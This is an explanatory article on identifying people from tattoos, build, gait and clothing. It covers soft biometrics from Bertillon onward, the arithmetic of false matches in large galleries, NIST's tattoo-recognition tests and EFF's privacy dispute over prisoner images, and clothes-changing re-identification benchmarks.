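# Should AI assistants identify people from tattoos, physique or other non-facial traits?

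## Naming a person without using the face

Identifying someone in an image means attaching a name to them, or an account or address that leads to a name. The face is the best-known way to do this, but a tattoo, build, gait, jacket or caption can also identify a person. AI assistants that answer questions about photographs have made this an everyday matter. Many of them decline to name a person from the face, but rules written about faces often do not cover the rest of the body. How much a tattoo or build reveals depends mostly on how many other people share it, and fairly simple arithmetic shows how many people each one rules out.

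### One photograph, five requests

A photograph shows a man standing on a street with his back to the camera and his face out of view. He has pushed up the sleeves of his canvas work jacket, and his left forearm has a tattoo of an anchor with a rope around it. Users who upload this picture to an assistant may want quite different things.

The user may only want a description, such as "a heavily built man in a brown jacket, seen from behind, with an anchor tattoo." This tells a blind user what anyone else could see in the photograph without identifying the man.

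A question about what the tattoo means is harder to classify. If the assistant answers that anchors are an old sailors' motif, it is sharing general knowledge about a symbol. If it also concludes that this man served in a navy, that is attribute inference, which means concluding something about a person from how they look. Inferring a person's faith from a cross or gang membership from a number is the same kind of step. These conclusions can be wrong even when the assistant reads the symbol correctly, since many people who have never been to sea have anchor tattoos.

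A user may instead have a folder of pictures from the same street and want to find every other one in which the man appears. Finding the same unnamed person in other images or video is called re-identification. It doesn't identify the man by name, but a caption on one of the matching pictures may include his name.

Suppose instead that the user asks, "Is this my cousin Daniel?" and adds a holiday photograph of Daniel's forearm. This is verification, because the user has proposed a name and the assistant makes one comparison. In identification, the user asks, "Who is this?" and the assistant has to supply the name.

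*What Else Does Your Biometric Data Reveal?*, a 2015 research survey by Dantcheva, Elia and Ross, draws the same distinctions for automatic systems. These systems compare a person's features with stored records to verify a claimed identity or determine an unknown one, while deducing attributes such as age or height is a separate task. In practice, requests to describe a person and requests to identify one overlap, because surveillance software can use a written description as a search query. *Person Retrieval in Surveillance Using Textual Query* (2021) gives the example of a man in a green T-shirt, blue jeans and a black cap, carrying a backpack. Someone who has the footage could also search it using a harmless description of a man on the street.

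### Soft biometrics, from Bertillon onwards

Researchers use the term "soft biometrics" for bodily and worn traits, such as height, build, gait, tattoos and clothing, that narrow down who someone is but are rarely enough on their own to identify the person. People were using such traits for identification long before the term existed.

Alphonse Bertillon became a clerk in the Identification Bureau of the Paris police in 1879. He needed a way to identify repeat offenders who gave false names. According to the Met's *Notation of Scars, Schematic Drawings*, a museum entry on one of his plates, his system combined eleven body measurements, a verbal description in a fixed vocabulary and standardised photographs, and his clerks also noted scars, tattoos and other "peculiar marks". In *Identification Anthropométrique*, Bertillon wrote that measurement is a mechanism of elimination, which shows above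 all that two records belong to different people, and that only the particular marks can give the certainty a court needs.

He made an exception for tattoos. He warned that a criminal hiding his identity would begin by covering his old tattoos with new ones, if possible copying those of the comrade whose name he had taken, so even a convincing match could mislead. He therefore recommended recording the design's exact size and position as well as its subject, and never letting a tattoo replace a full record of ordinary scars.

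The modern term, "soft biometrics", came with computers. Dantcheva, Velardo and colleagues credit Anil Jain's research group with introducing it, and note that it covers most of what Bertillon recorded. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (2019) repeats the group's definition of soft biometrics as traits that give some information about a user but "lack the distinctiveness and permanence to sufficiently differentiate two individuals". Jain's group wanted to use these traits to supplement the main evidence, such as a fingerprint. Many systems already collected gender, age and height at enrolment but didn't use them. In an experiment with 263 users, adding gender, ethnicity and height improved a fingerprint system by about 5%. *Integrating Faces, Fingerprints, and Soft Biometric Traits for User Recognition* (Jain, Nandakumar and Lu, 2004) adds that the gain appears only if the soft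 traits complement the main evidence.

The rule for combining the two, which Dantcheva and colleagues set out, is Bayes' rule. Write x for the main evidence, say a fingerprint, and y for the soft trait. The probability that the person is candidate i is then

P(i | x, y) = p(y | i) · P(i | x) / Σⱼ p(y | j) · P(j | x)

The formula multiplies each candidate's probability from the fingerprint by how well the soft trait fits that candidate, then rescales the results so that they total one. If a smudged print leaves two candidates, one at 60% and one at 40%, and the height on camera is four times as likely for the second, the second rises to about 73% and overtakes the first. Without the fingerprint, the search might start from a million equally likely people. A trait that fits one of them four times as well as it fits anyone else then raises that person's probability from one in a million to about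 four in a million. The trait is equally informative in both cases, but in the second, no stronger evidence has already narrowed the candidates. An assistant looking at the man's forearm is in the second situation, because it has no fingerprint.

It is also unclear how distinctive these traits can be and how long they last, which *Some Research Problems in Biometrics* listed as an open problem in 2019. Clothing is a particularly short-lived clue, and *Person Retrieval in Surveillance Using Textual Query* calls worn and behavioural attributes highly inconsistent over time. The man's jacket may help to find him in other pictures from the same afternoon, but somebody else may be wearing it a week later.

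### How far a trait narrows the field

Information theory measures identifying information in bits. If a fact is true of a fraction p of people, learning it supplies −log₂ p bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. According to a primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, someone's star sign is worth 3.58 bits and a birthday 8.51, while picking one person out of the whole world takes about 33. Bertillon had reasoned in the same way about scars. "A scar on the chest" becomes twice as telling if the clerk notes which side it is on, twice again if he adds that it slants, and twice again if he gives the direction of the slant, so the three details together add three bits.

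Suppose that the man in the photograph lives in a city of 1,000,000 adults. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Suppose further that 1 adult in 5,000 has this anchor design on a forearm, and that 1 in 10 has his build. (The frequencies are invented for the example.)

- The tattoo supplies 12.3 bits and leaves 200 people.
- The build supplies another 3.3 bits and leaves 20.

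An assistant that picks a name from those twenty, with nothing else to go on, is right 5% of the time, even though the clues look very specific and have ruled out 999,980 people.

In the 1890s, the British authorities kept a printed register of convicted criminals sorted by their distinctive marks. *Best Means Available for Identifying Habitual Criminals*, a government committee's 1894 report, examined how well it worked. The 1892 volume listed 28 people with a tattooed ring on the second finger of the left hand, and only three of those entries gave a second distinctive mark. A policeman who had arrested a man with such a ring would have had at least 25 cases to look up in that volume alone, and many more in earlier ones. The committee thought that more detailed descriptions would largely solve this problem but make the index too complicated to manage.

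An ordinary detail can supply the remaining bits, though. If the work jacket carries the logo of a firm that employs 500 people in the city, or 1 adult in 2,000, the logo supplies about 11 bits, when only 4.3 were missing. An average of 0.01 other people would still match. A logo is a contextual clue, something outside the body that points to who a person is, and here it narrows the search far more than the man's build does. Ordinary facts combine in the same way. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* cites Latanya Sweeney's finding, from 1990 census data, that zip code, sex and birth date together identify 87% of Americans, though none of the three comes close to doing so alone.

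### When traits go together

Narrowing 200 people to 20 assumes that the man's build is as common among people with the anchor tattoo as among everyone else. Statisticians call this independence. If it holds, one can multiply the fractions or add the bits, but it is often false.

If the design is popular among dock workers, and half of the people who wear it are heavily built, then the build reduces 200 candidates to 100. That is one bit of information instead of the 3.3 given by the simple sum, and a name picked from the remaining group would be right 1% of the time. A dock worker's jacket might then add almost nothing. The simple sum can also underestimate how much a trait narrows the search. If only 1 wearer in 50 had that build, four people would remain and a guess would be right 25% of the time. The correct calculation uses the frequency of each new trait among the people who already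 fit the earlier ones, and hardly anyone who looks at a photograph knows that number. EFF gives an example where it is known exactly. Learning that someone is a Capricorn provides 3.58 bits to a person who knows nothing about them, but only 1.63 to a person who already knows they were born in December.

The same mistake, treating related traits as independent, inflated the early claims for Bertillon's measurements. The English statistician Francis Galton objected that stature goes with the length of the foot and forearm, so the assumption of independence "cannot be accepted as correct" (reprinted in Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*). He still thought the measurements were of considerable use as "supplementary evidence", and Jain's group took a similar view of soft traits more than a century later. In December 1888 the Royal Society received Galton's *Co-relations and their Measurement,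 chiefly from Anthropometric Data*, which set out to define and measure correlation, using the lengths of the arm and leg as an example. Bertillon saw the problem in scars. Shoemakers cut themselves in the same places with the same knife, so he told his clerks to vary the marks they recorded.

An extreme form of dependence, easy to overlook, arises when the same trait is used both to find a person and to confirm the match. Suppose a user searches the web for the anchor tattoo, finds a man called Daniel who has one, and then asks an assistant whether Daniel and the man on the street have the same tattoo. The answer may well be yes, but the user found Daniel by searching for that tattoo, and any of the 200 wearers would have matched too. To learn anything new, the user would have to check something else, such as the exact position of the rope or a scar beside the tattoo.

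### Searching a large gallery

The calculations so far assumed that one can tell whether two tattoos are the same. In practice, different people wear the same design, and image-matching software also makes errors. Suppose a matcher finds the true tattoo 90% of the time and wrongly reports a match in 1 out of 10,000 comparisons between different tattoos. (These rates are hypothetical, but researchers have tested the accuracy of real tattoo matchers.) This matcher would work well for verification, because if the user's cousin is not the man in the picture, it will wrongly say that he is only about once in 10,000 tries.

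To identify someone, the software compares the photograph with a gallery, which is a stored set of images or records. If the gallery holds 1,000,000 people with one tattoo each, a false match rate of one in 10,000 produces about 100 false matches per search. The gallery contains at most one true match, and the software misses it 10% of the time. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the names it returns are therefore correct.

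*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) treats the related question of how likely a search is to return at least one false match. If f is the error rate of a single comparison and N the size of the gallery, the chance is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. For the matcher above, f is 1/10,000, and the results change a great deal with N:

| People in the gallery | False matches expected | Chance of at least one | Share of matches that are right, if the man is in the gallery |
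|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 0.9% |

Every row uses the same software. Searching among the hundred employees of one firm is very different from searching a national database, and readers can learn little about either search from an accuracy figure that omits the gallery size.

The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that the error rate of a single comparison stays the same as the gallery grows. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) provides decent support for this. It reports error rates that barely changed between 1,000 and 64,000 synthetic subjects, and between 1,000 and 10,000 subjects with features taken from face images. These results are not about tattoos, but they suggest that multiplying is a fair first approximation. The second assumption, that every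 person in the gallery is equally likely to cause a false match, is shakier. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* shows that false positives are more frequent for people from groups that make up a large part of the gallery. The same presumably holds for tattoo designs. In a gallery full of anchors, a plain anchor should produce more than its share of false matches, and a portrait of somebody's grandmother should produce fewer.

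### When the man is not in the gallery

The true match was "at most one" because nobody had checked that the man was in the gallery. In a closed-set search, the person is known to be there. In an open-set search he may not be, so the system must decide whether he is anyone on record and, if so, who. *Open-set Person Re-identification* (2014) treats the closed-set search as a special case in which the system accepts every picture as someone on record. An accuracy figure from a closed-set test therefore doesn't measure how well the system decides whether a person is on record at all, which is the decision that matters most for a stranger.

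Most systems make that decision with a threshold. If the best match scores below it, the system reports that the person is not in the gallery. As *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) explains, the threshold has to balance two errors, naming someone who is not in the gallery and missing someone who is. In the example, reducing 100 false matches to one would take a threshold strict enough to allow only one false match per million comparisons. The matcher would then also reject more correct matches, so the 90% would fall by an amount that depends on the software. If the man is not in the gallery, any name the system returns is wrong, however high the match scores. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* mentions wrongful arrests as a possible consequence.

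This is also why a famous person's tattoo can identify him when a stranger's equally elaborate one may not. An assistant does not necessarily hold a gallery in the strict sense, but the people whose captioned pictures it has learned from, or can look up, serve much the same purpose. A well-known footballer appears in that set many times, with his forearm photographed from every side, and having several stored images of the same person also tends to reduce false matches in biometric search. A stranger may not appear at all. If he doesn't, the assistant cannot find his name however well it compares tattoos, and the only correct answer is that the picture does not show who he is.

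A famous person's tattoo can lead to the wrong name because fans copy it. Suppose 300 fans have the same tattoo as a footballer, on the same forearm. If everyone who has it is equally likely to be in the picture, a close-up with no other clues shows the footballer about once in 300 times, but a search of well-known people would return his name. A picture of the arm in his club's shirt in the middle of a league match rules out nearly all of the fans, while a picture of it in a supermarket queue leaves most of them as candidates.

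## How software matches tattoos, and the dispute over the research

The matcher in those calculations was invented, but real ones exist. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that measures how well biometric software performs, organised two tests of them, in 2014–15 and 2016–18. Both used photographs that police and prisons had taken of people in custody. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to not far above chance, depending on what the software had to find. The way NIST obtained and shared the photographs led to a long dispute with EFF.

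### From photograph to ranked list

US police have traditionally searched for tattoos by keyword. An officer files each photograph under a label from a standard list. *Tattoo Recognition Technology* (Ngan, Quinn and Grother, 2016) describes the drawbacks of this method. The list is finite while new designs keep appearing, one tattoo may need several labels, abstract designs fit no label, and two examiners may label the same tattoo differently. Image matching compares the pictures directly, without labels.

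The software would first have to detect whether the photograph of the man in the work jacket contains a tattoo. It would then locate the anchor, draw a box around it and crop away everything else. Without cropping, a patterned shirt in the picture can produce a match with somebody else's patterned shirt.

Next, the software turns the cropped picture into numbers. Older matchers look for keypoints, small patches with a distinctive pattern of light and dark, such as the tip of the anchor or a place where the rope crosses it, and describe each one using a formula written by engineers. If many patches in two photographs have similar descriptions and lie in roughly the same arrangement, the software treats the tattoos as a match. Newer matchers use a neural network to convert the whole picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the network until two photographs of the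 same tattoo produce similar lists and photographs of different tattoos produce dissimilar ones.

A police system does this work in advance for every photograph in its gallery. When a new photograph arrives, the system compares its numbers with each stored set and returns a ranked list of the closest ones. A person then has to decide whether any of the candidates is the same tattoo. Ngan and colleagues expect that a person will always have to do this, so their main measure is the "rank 10 hit rate", the share of searches in which the right tattoo is among the first ten results. A search can therefore count as a success even if the other nine tattoos belong to other people.

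### What makes a match fail

Many failures start with the photograph. Skin stretches when a forearm twists, so a tattooed rope may look straight in one picture and curved in another. Ngan and colleagues found that large distortions and changes of viewpoint caused missed matches, as did poor light, blur, body hair and low contrast between ink and skin. The software also has less to compare if only part of the tattoo is visible.

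Tattoos also change. In one failed search, the wearer had added so much ink over the years that the whole design looked different. The effect of ageing is less clear. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2018) say in *Tattoo Recognition Technology*, their report on the second test, that they did not study it, but they did notice that the software often failed to locate very faded tattoos.

Some designs are hard to match in any photograph. Teardrops and dots have almost no detail to compare. The software also confused different tattoos with similar lettering, and it sometimes matched a picture of a fist to pictures of other fists.

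Many people have the same popular stock designs, like the anchor, so software can match a design correctly and still point to the wrong person. A sharper picture may reveal small differences in the line work that an ordinary one may not.

### The Tatt-C challenge

NIST ran its first test, the Tattoo Recognition Technology Challenge (Tatt-C), from September 2014 to May 2015, sponsored by the FBI. EFF describes the dataset as 15,000 images that the FBI had obtained from prisoners. Ngan and colleagues give the total as 16,716 and say only that law enforcement had collected them. Six organisations submitted results, though not all attempted all five tests. The last column shows the best result in each test, given as a rank 10 hit rate for every test except detection.

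| Test | What the software had to do | Searches | Images in the gallery | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a picture contains a tattoo | 2,349 pictures | no gallery | 96.3% |
| Identification | Find another photograph of the same tattoo on the same person | 157 | 4,375 | 99.4% |
| Region of interest | Find the whole tattoo from a piece of it | 297 | 4,363 | 97.0% |
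| Mixed media | Find tattoos that resemble a sketch, a print or graffiti | 181 | 55 | 36.5% |
| Similarity | Find similar tattoos on other people | 851 | 272 | 14.9% |

MorphoTrak, a company that sells biometric systems to police, had the best results in the first three tests. Its 99.4% amounts to one miss in 157 searches. The conditions were favourable, though. Participants ran their own software on images for which they already had the answers, and NIST relied on their honesty. Every search was closed-set, meaning that the gallery always contained a match. The galleries were also small. The rank 10 hit rate was 0.6% to 41% lower, depending on the algorithm, in the gallery of 4,375 images than in one of 43. In the detection test, all the pictures without tattoos were faces. Some developers therefore used face detectors to rule pictures out, and the detectors failed on tattoos of faces.

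The two low scores, both by the non-profit MITRE Corporation, come from a different kind of task, in which the software had to find designs that resembled each other, whoever wore them. Ten images drawn at random from a gallery of 55 would include any particular one 18% of the time, so MITRE's score of 36.5% is at best about twice as good as chance. In the similarity test, the same calculation puts chance at 3.7%, and MITRE scored 14.9%.

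Part of the difficulty was what researchers call the semantic gap. A person can see that a realistic anchor and a cartoon anchor are both anchors, but the software of the time compared colours, shapes and textures. The people who prepared the test also grouped some tattoos by meaning and others by appearance, so software that compared appearances well could still lose marks. Ngan and colleagues think this may have lowered the scores, and they were not sure that anyone could define "similar" consistently.

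Police would also use the two kinds of search for different purposes. Ngan and colleagues link the identification and region-of-interest tests to identifying a person, and the similarity test to gang affiliation. For the man on the street, an identification search would look for earlier photographs of his arm, while a similarity search would return a list of other people with anchor tattoos, who may never have met.

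### The Tatt-E evaluation

The second test, the Tattoo Recognition Technology Evaluation (Tatt-E), was harder to game because NIST ran the software on images its developers had never seen. Most of the images came from the Michigan State Police and the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida. Only MorphoTrak and the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part, submitting their software in 2017. NIST used 11,921 photographs to search a gallery of 100,000.

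The best algorithm, one of MorphoTrak's, put the right tattoo first in 67.9% of searches and among the first ten in 72.1%. Reading further down the list hardly helped, since about a quarter of searches did not return the right tattoo in the first 300 results. Anyone who took the top result would have picked the wrong tattoo about one time in three, even though these were again closed-set searches.

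A larger gallery explains only a little of the fall from 99.4% to 72.1%. Increasing the gallery from 20,000 images to 100,000 lowered the best algorithm's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. If the same holds for smaller galleries, size accounts for about five points of the 27-point fall. The rest is presumably because the photographs were harder and developers hadn't seen them beforehand.

Finding the tattoo within the picture was a large part of the problem. When a person cropped the search photograph by hand, the best rank 10 hit rate rose to 84.8%, which removed nearly half of the misses. Detecting whether a picture contained a tattoo at all was easier than locating it. The best detectors recognised 99.5% of tattoo pictures and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The most accurate algorithms for locating tattoos drew a box around them accurately enough in 89.5% of cases, but in only 73%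 when the picture contained three or more.

The algorithms did especially badly on small tattoos. When the tattoo filled 1% of the picture or less, every algorithm missed it in more than 60% of searches, even after cropping. Ngan and colleagues attribute this to blur and low resolution. The typical search photograph was only 480 by 600 pixels, so 1% of it is a patch about 54 pixels square. A modern phone would record a forearm across the street in more detail, so the limit probably depends on the number of pixels on the tattoo rather than its share of the picture.

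Accuracy also varied with skin tone. The Chinese Academy's algorithms had difficulty with very dark skin, while MorphoTrak's were not much affected. Most of the tattoos that the software failed to detect were either small in the picture or low in contrast on very dark skin. NIST's measure of skin tone was rough because it used the brightness of the bottom row of pixels in the box, which sometimes showed clothing.

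NIST also tested searches using 1,036 sketches of tattoos. The best algorithm had the right tattoo among its first 10 results 40% of the time, and one algorithm had it among its first 300 results 71% of the time. Ngan and colleagues call this a best case because the artists drew the sketches from photographs of the tattoos. Sketches based on a witness's memory would probably produce fewer matches.

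Two figures in EFF's account of Tatt-E make the software look more accurate than it was. EFF writes that accuracy rose to 95% with infrared photographs, but accuracy on the same 150 tattoos was even higher in ordinary light, and about half of these search photographs came from the same session as the gallery picture. EFF also cites accuracy as high as 99% on pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, but that figure measures how well the software detected tattoos, not how well it matched them.

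EFF is right, however, that NIST did not publish a false positive rate, the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return a match anyway. In trial runs, such searches sometimes returned the same tattoo on somebody else. Ngan and colleagues compare this to face recognition with twins in the database, and conclude that tattoos "cannot be used as a primary biometric". They left the rate out because removing the duplicates would have taken more labour than they had, and because they thought that finding the same tattoo on different people might be useful to investigators. These are reasonable explanations, but without a false positive rate nobody can repeat the earlier false-match calculation with real figures.

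The Tatt-E software dates from 2017, and image recognition has improved a lot since then, so its hit rates don't show how well the best systems of 2026 perform. Better software should find more of the small or badly lit tattoos, but it cannot change how many people share a design.

### Consent, ethics review and sharing

EFF published its investigation of the programme in June 2016, before Tatt-E began, and asked NIST to suspend the work. Several of its objections did not depend on how well the software performed.

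The authorities had taken the pictures for their own records, and the people in them had not agreed to take part in research. Prisoners cannot refuse when staff photograph their tattoos. EFF notes that some pictures show them in prison uniform or handcuffs, or lifting their clothes to expose skin they would normally cover. Under the Common Rule, the US regulations on research with human subjects, a review board that includes a prisoner or a prisoners' representative must approve research on prisoners, but Tatt-C did not go through that process.

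The researchers applied for an ethics ruling in March 2015, about six months after the challenge opened. On 10 April, Romine (2015), the director of the NIST laboratory responsible, ruled in *Determination for ITL Project# ITL-0002* that the work did not involve human subjects. Romine explained that the application was late because nobody had known that one was necessary. Participants had already received the images, so the ruling came too late to stop NIST from sharing them. They could still submit results until 4 May, contrary to EFF's claim that the experiments were already complete. EFF also objects that the application described the images as "operationally collected" without saying that they came from prisoners.

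NIST responded to the investigation by saying that the database contained only images, with no information about the people, and that the project measured algorithms. According to EFF's *NIST Tatt-C Dataset* (2020), a letter to institutions that had requested the data, a NIST reviewer later reasoned that the algorithms were the subjects of the research. This reasoning has some merit, because measuring a hit rate reveals nothing about any particular prisoner. But NIST had also relied on the claim that nobody could readily identify the prisoners. A reviewer who looked at the images could have seen that this was wrong for some of them, because the tattoos contained names and dates of birth.

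By September 2015, NIST had also given the images to nineteen organisations, including eight companies. After EFF complained, NIST stopped distributing 28 images that might contain personal information, but EFF found no sign that NIST had asked earlier recipients to delete their copies. NIST also revised a poster that showed police how to photograph tattoos, replacing the prisoners with a shirtless NIST research manager who had the word "TATTOO" drawn on his skin in marker.

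NIST handled the second round differently. NIST (2016) ruled on images from Pinellas County in January 2016, before the researchers started work on them. Romine (2016), in *Determination for ITL Project #ITL-16-0018*, recorded the same decision for images from Tennessee's prisons that April. Both rulings again found no human subjects. NIST also ran Tatt-E in-house, so it did not send the police images to anyone. It had planned the in-house test for a different reason, because the first Tatt-C report had already recommended a closed test to prevent cheating. The change largely answers the objection about sharing, but the people in the photographs still had no say.

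### The lawsuit and the fate of the dataset

EFF began requesting the programme's records before it published its investigation. Courthouse News reports that by August 2016 NIST had identified a further 180 pages and released 144 of them. In November 2017 EFF sued NIST and the FBI under the Freedom of Information Act. The suit, *EFF v. Department of Commerce*, sought access to documents, not a ruling on whether the government may match tattoos.

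The records EFF obtained included a list of institutions that had requested the dataset. In early 2020, EFF asked these institutions to delete the images and review any research based on them. It then published the replies of 26 institutions. Eight had deleted the images or no longer held them, two found no trace of ever having had them, and fifteen gave no substantive answer. The University of Campinas in Brazil refused to delete the images right away, telling EFF that one of its professors would keep using them until the end of the year. It also said its researchers needed ethics review only for human data collected in Brazil.

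NIST no longer distributes the dataset, but it cannot recall existing copies. One former company owner believed he had destroyed his copy, but found three of the images on his computer after EFF's letter arrived.

### When a tattoo leads to a name

Other objections concern what someone can learn from a single picture, and they apply to an assistant as much as to a police database. The FBI had removed names from the files that accompanied the images, but not from the tattoos themselves. According to EFF, several tattoos spelled out the names of relatives, and one gave a 14-year-old's name and date of birth. EFF identified one person from the information in a tattoo "within minutes with a Google search". This required no matching software, and many assistants can now read a tattoo and use a search engine.

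A tattoo with no text can lead to a name if another picture of it has a caption naming the person. EFF cites a presentation showing that researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute could match tattoos from websites to a national criminal database. The same kind of search could start with an anonymous picture and find a captioned one on social media. Tatt-E suggests that in 2017 such a search would often have failed with ordinary photographs and a large gallery. Even so, removing names from a dataset protects people only weakly if the same tattoos appear elsewhere with names attached.

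Both sides overstated their case on how far a tattoo identifies someone. EFF writes that "a tattoo is unique to the person who wears it", but NIST's trial searches found near-identical tattoos on different people. NIST's researchers wrote in their application for the ethics ruling that tattoos were not well suited to identifying individuals and served to narrow a pool of possibilities. That is fair for a tattoo of an anchor, but not for one of a child's name and date of birth. It is also hard to reconcile with the programme's report, a few months later, of a 99.4% hit rate under the heading of "tattoo identification".

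Some uses of the technology are hard to object to, such as identifying the victims of mass disasters and rescuing missing or exploited children, both of which Ngan and colleagues mention. After a disaster, investigators may have a list of missing people and can check a possible match against dental records or DNA. A user who photographs a stranger usually has no such list and no other evidence to check a match against.

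### Sorting people by symbol

EFF's remaining objection is to searches that don't require a name. Many of the images in the similarity and mixed-media tests showed Catholic symbols, such as the crucifixion or praying hands with a rosary. EFF argues that software that finds everyone with a similar cross lets the police list people by religion, and that the same method would work for politics or union membership.

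NIST's early documents support this reading. Ngan, Quinn and Grother (2015) wrote in the original Tatt-C report, *Tattoo Recognition Technology*, that tattoos provide "valuable information on an individual's affiliations or beliefs". A workshop slide mentioned religious beliefs and political ideology. After EFF complained, NIST removed such statements. The release notes to the 2016 edition do not explain what changed. NIST said it had updated its materials "to more clearly reflect the intent of this project", which was to measure accuracy, and that the project was not about police policy. Yet the 2016 edition still describes the similarity test as a way to find other members of a gang.

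FBI slides that EFF obtained through its lawsuit are harder to reconcile with NIST's account. According to EFF, the FBI told participants in one presentation that it wanted to use tattoos to establish "affiliation", including gang membership and "terrorist relevance". In another, which opened with a picture of Christian, Jewish, Hindu and Taoist symbols, it asked for "a one stop database to tell us what a symbol means". NIST may well have wanted only to measure accuracy, but the FBI, which sponsored the research, had wider plans for the results.

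EFF argues that a tattoo, unlike a fingerprint, is legally speech. In *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), the federal appeals court for the western states called tattooing "a form of pure expression entitled to full constitutional protection". That case was about a city's ban on tattoo parlours, so it protects people who want to get a tattoo but does not settle whether police may photograph tattoos or compare them. Anyone who wears a visible symbol also expects people to read it. EFF's argument is stronger when the authorities compile what they read, because people may avoid getting a tattoo, or have an old one removed, if it can put them on a list. According to EFF's complaint, quoted in Nextgov's *Government Sued Over Tattoo Recognition Technology* (2017), false associations with gangs had already led an increasing number of people "to remove their tattoos". The excerpt gives no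 figure, but US officials have used tattoos as evidence of gang membership in deportation cases.

Better matching would not remove this objection. Two people can have identical six-pointed stars, one as a sign of Jewish faith and the other as the emblem of the Gangster Disciples, a Chicago street gang. People also leave gangs and keep the tattoo, and EFF notes that gang members have tattooed some women by force.

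In 2015 the software was too poor for this to work on a large scale, and Tatt-E left out the similarity test. Current assistants can recognise that two very different drawings both show a crucifix, which the Tatt-C software could not do, so the objection is stronger now than when EFF first made it. A rule against naming people does not address it, because a user can sort photographs by religion without knowing who anyone is.

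## How software follows people by build, gait and clothing

Tattoo software has nothing to compare when sleeves cover a person's tattoos. Other software compares the whole figure, including build, clothes and, in video, the way the person walks. It is mainly used for re-identification, which means finding the same unnamed person on other cameras. In published tests, it is close to perfect when people keep the same clothes on and much less accurate when they change. Police in the United States already use a commercial product that follows people without using their faces.

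### From a picture of a body to a ranked list

Suppose several cameras cover the street, and an investigator wants every clip that shows the man. The software first has to detect each person in each frame, draw a box around the body, and track the person from one frame to the next. Detection and tracking can both fail before any matching begins. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) describe FarSight, a system they built for a US intelligence research programme. They added a second detector because the first sometimes mistook objects such as traffic cones for people. They also had to fix their tracker, which could swap two people's identities when one walked in front of the other.

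Next, a neural network turns each cropped picture into an embedding, as in the newer tattoo matchers, but this network was trained on pictures of whole people taken by different cameras.

The software then compares these lists of numbers, usually by their cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, this is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The length of a, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

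Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the picture of the man gives (0.8, 0.6). A second picture of him, from another camera, gives (0.6, 0.8), so the similarity between the two is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A picture of a different man in a brown jacket gives (1, 0), and its similarity to the first picture is 0.80. A picture of a woman in a white coat gives (−0.6, 0.8), and its similarity to the first picture is 0.

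Finally, the software sorts the gallery by these scores and shows the investigator the highest-scoring pictures. The man's second picture comes first, followed by the stranger in the brown jacket. If the man had never passed the other camera, the stranger would have come first, because the software ranks the pictures even when none of them shows the right person.

All this takes little time. In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) computed embeddings for 17,896 pictures in 54 seconds on a single graphics processor.

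### Rank-1 accuracy and mean average precision

Researchers mostly report two measures. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision, or mAP, also reflects how high that person's other pictures rank in the list. At each correct picture, researchers calculate the share of results so far that are correct. They average those shares to score the search, then average the scores over all searches to get mAP.

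Suppose that the gallery holds three pictures of the man and two of a woman with a red umbrella, among many of other people.

| Person sought | Positions of the correct pictures | Top result correct? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 1, 4 and 6 | Yes | (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.67 |
| The woman | 2 and 4 | No | (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50 |

Rank-1 accuracy over the two searches is 50%, and mAP is about 58%. An investigator who needs one good clip of the man cares mostly about rank-1. If she wants to reconstruct his whole afternoon, she also needs a high mAP, because otherwise many of his pictures will be far down the list among pictures of strangers.

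### Same clothes and changed clothes

*Thinking Before Matching* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 96.5% on Market-1501, a widely used benchmark. But Nir and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks assume people wear the same clothes throughout. The footage usually comes from a single day, so software can do well by recognising clothes.

Other datasets contain the same people in different outfits. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes two of them. PRCC has 33,698 images of 221 people, each in two outfits, and LTCC has 17,119 images of 152 people, with up to 14 outfits each. In the clothes-changing test, the person sought never wears the same outfit in the search picture and the gallery. Nir and colleagues' best results show how much difference this makes:

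| Dataset | Clothing | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | Same | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| PRCC | Changed | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| LTCC | Same in some gallery pictures | 93.8% | 67.7% |
| LTCC | Changed | 60.9% | 33.3% |

Nir and colleagues designed their method to handle changes of clothing. Methods without that aim usually lose more accuracy when people change clothes. *QA-ReID* (2026) found a sharp drop for conventional methods. The system that scored 96.5% on Market-1501 scored only 46.4% on PRCC with changed clothes, although its training data included pictures from PRCC.

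However, the gap is narrowing. In Nir and colleagues' comparison, a method from 2022 reached rank-1 accuracy of 55.2% on PRCC and 40.1% on LTCC, so the best results have risen by about 20 points in four years. The galleries are still tiny. PRCC contains only 221 people, fewer than can pass along a city street in an hour.

These figures also don't isolate non-facial traits, because the box around a body normally includes the head. A 2026 competition tested those traits better by using overhead cameras that didn't capture faces. Nir and colleagues' method put the right person first in 99.8% of searches using colour pictures and 97.2% using depth images, which record only how far away each point is. People wore the same clothes throughout, so this is strong evidence that software can follow someone through a building without seeing their face, but it doesn't show that the software would recognise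 them the next day in different clothes.

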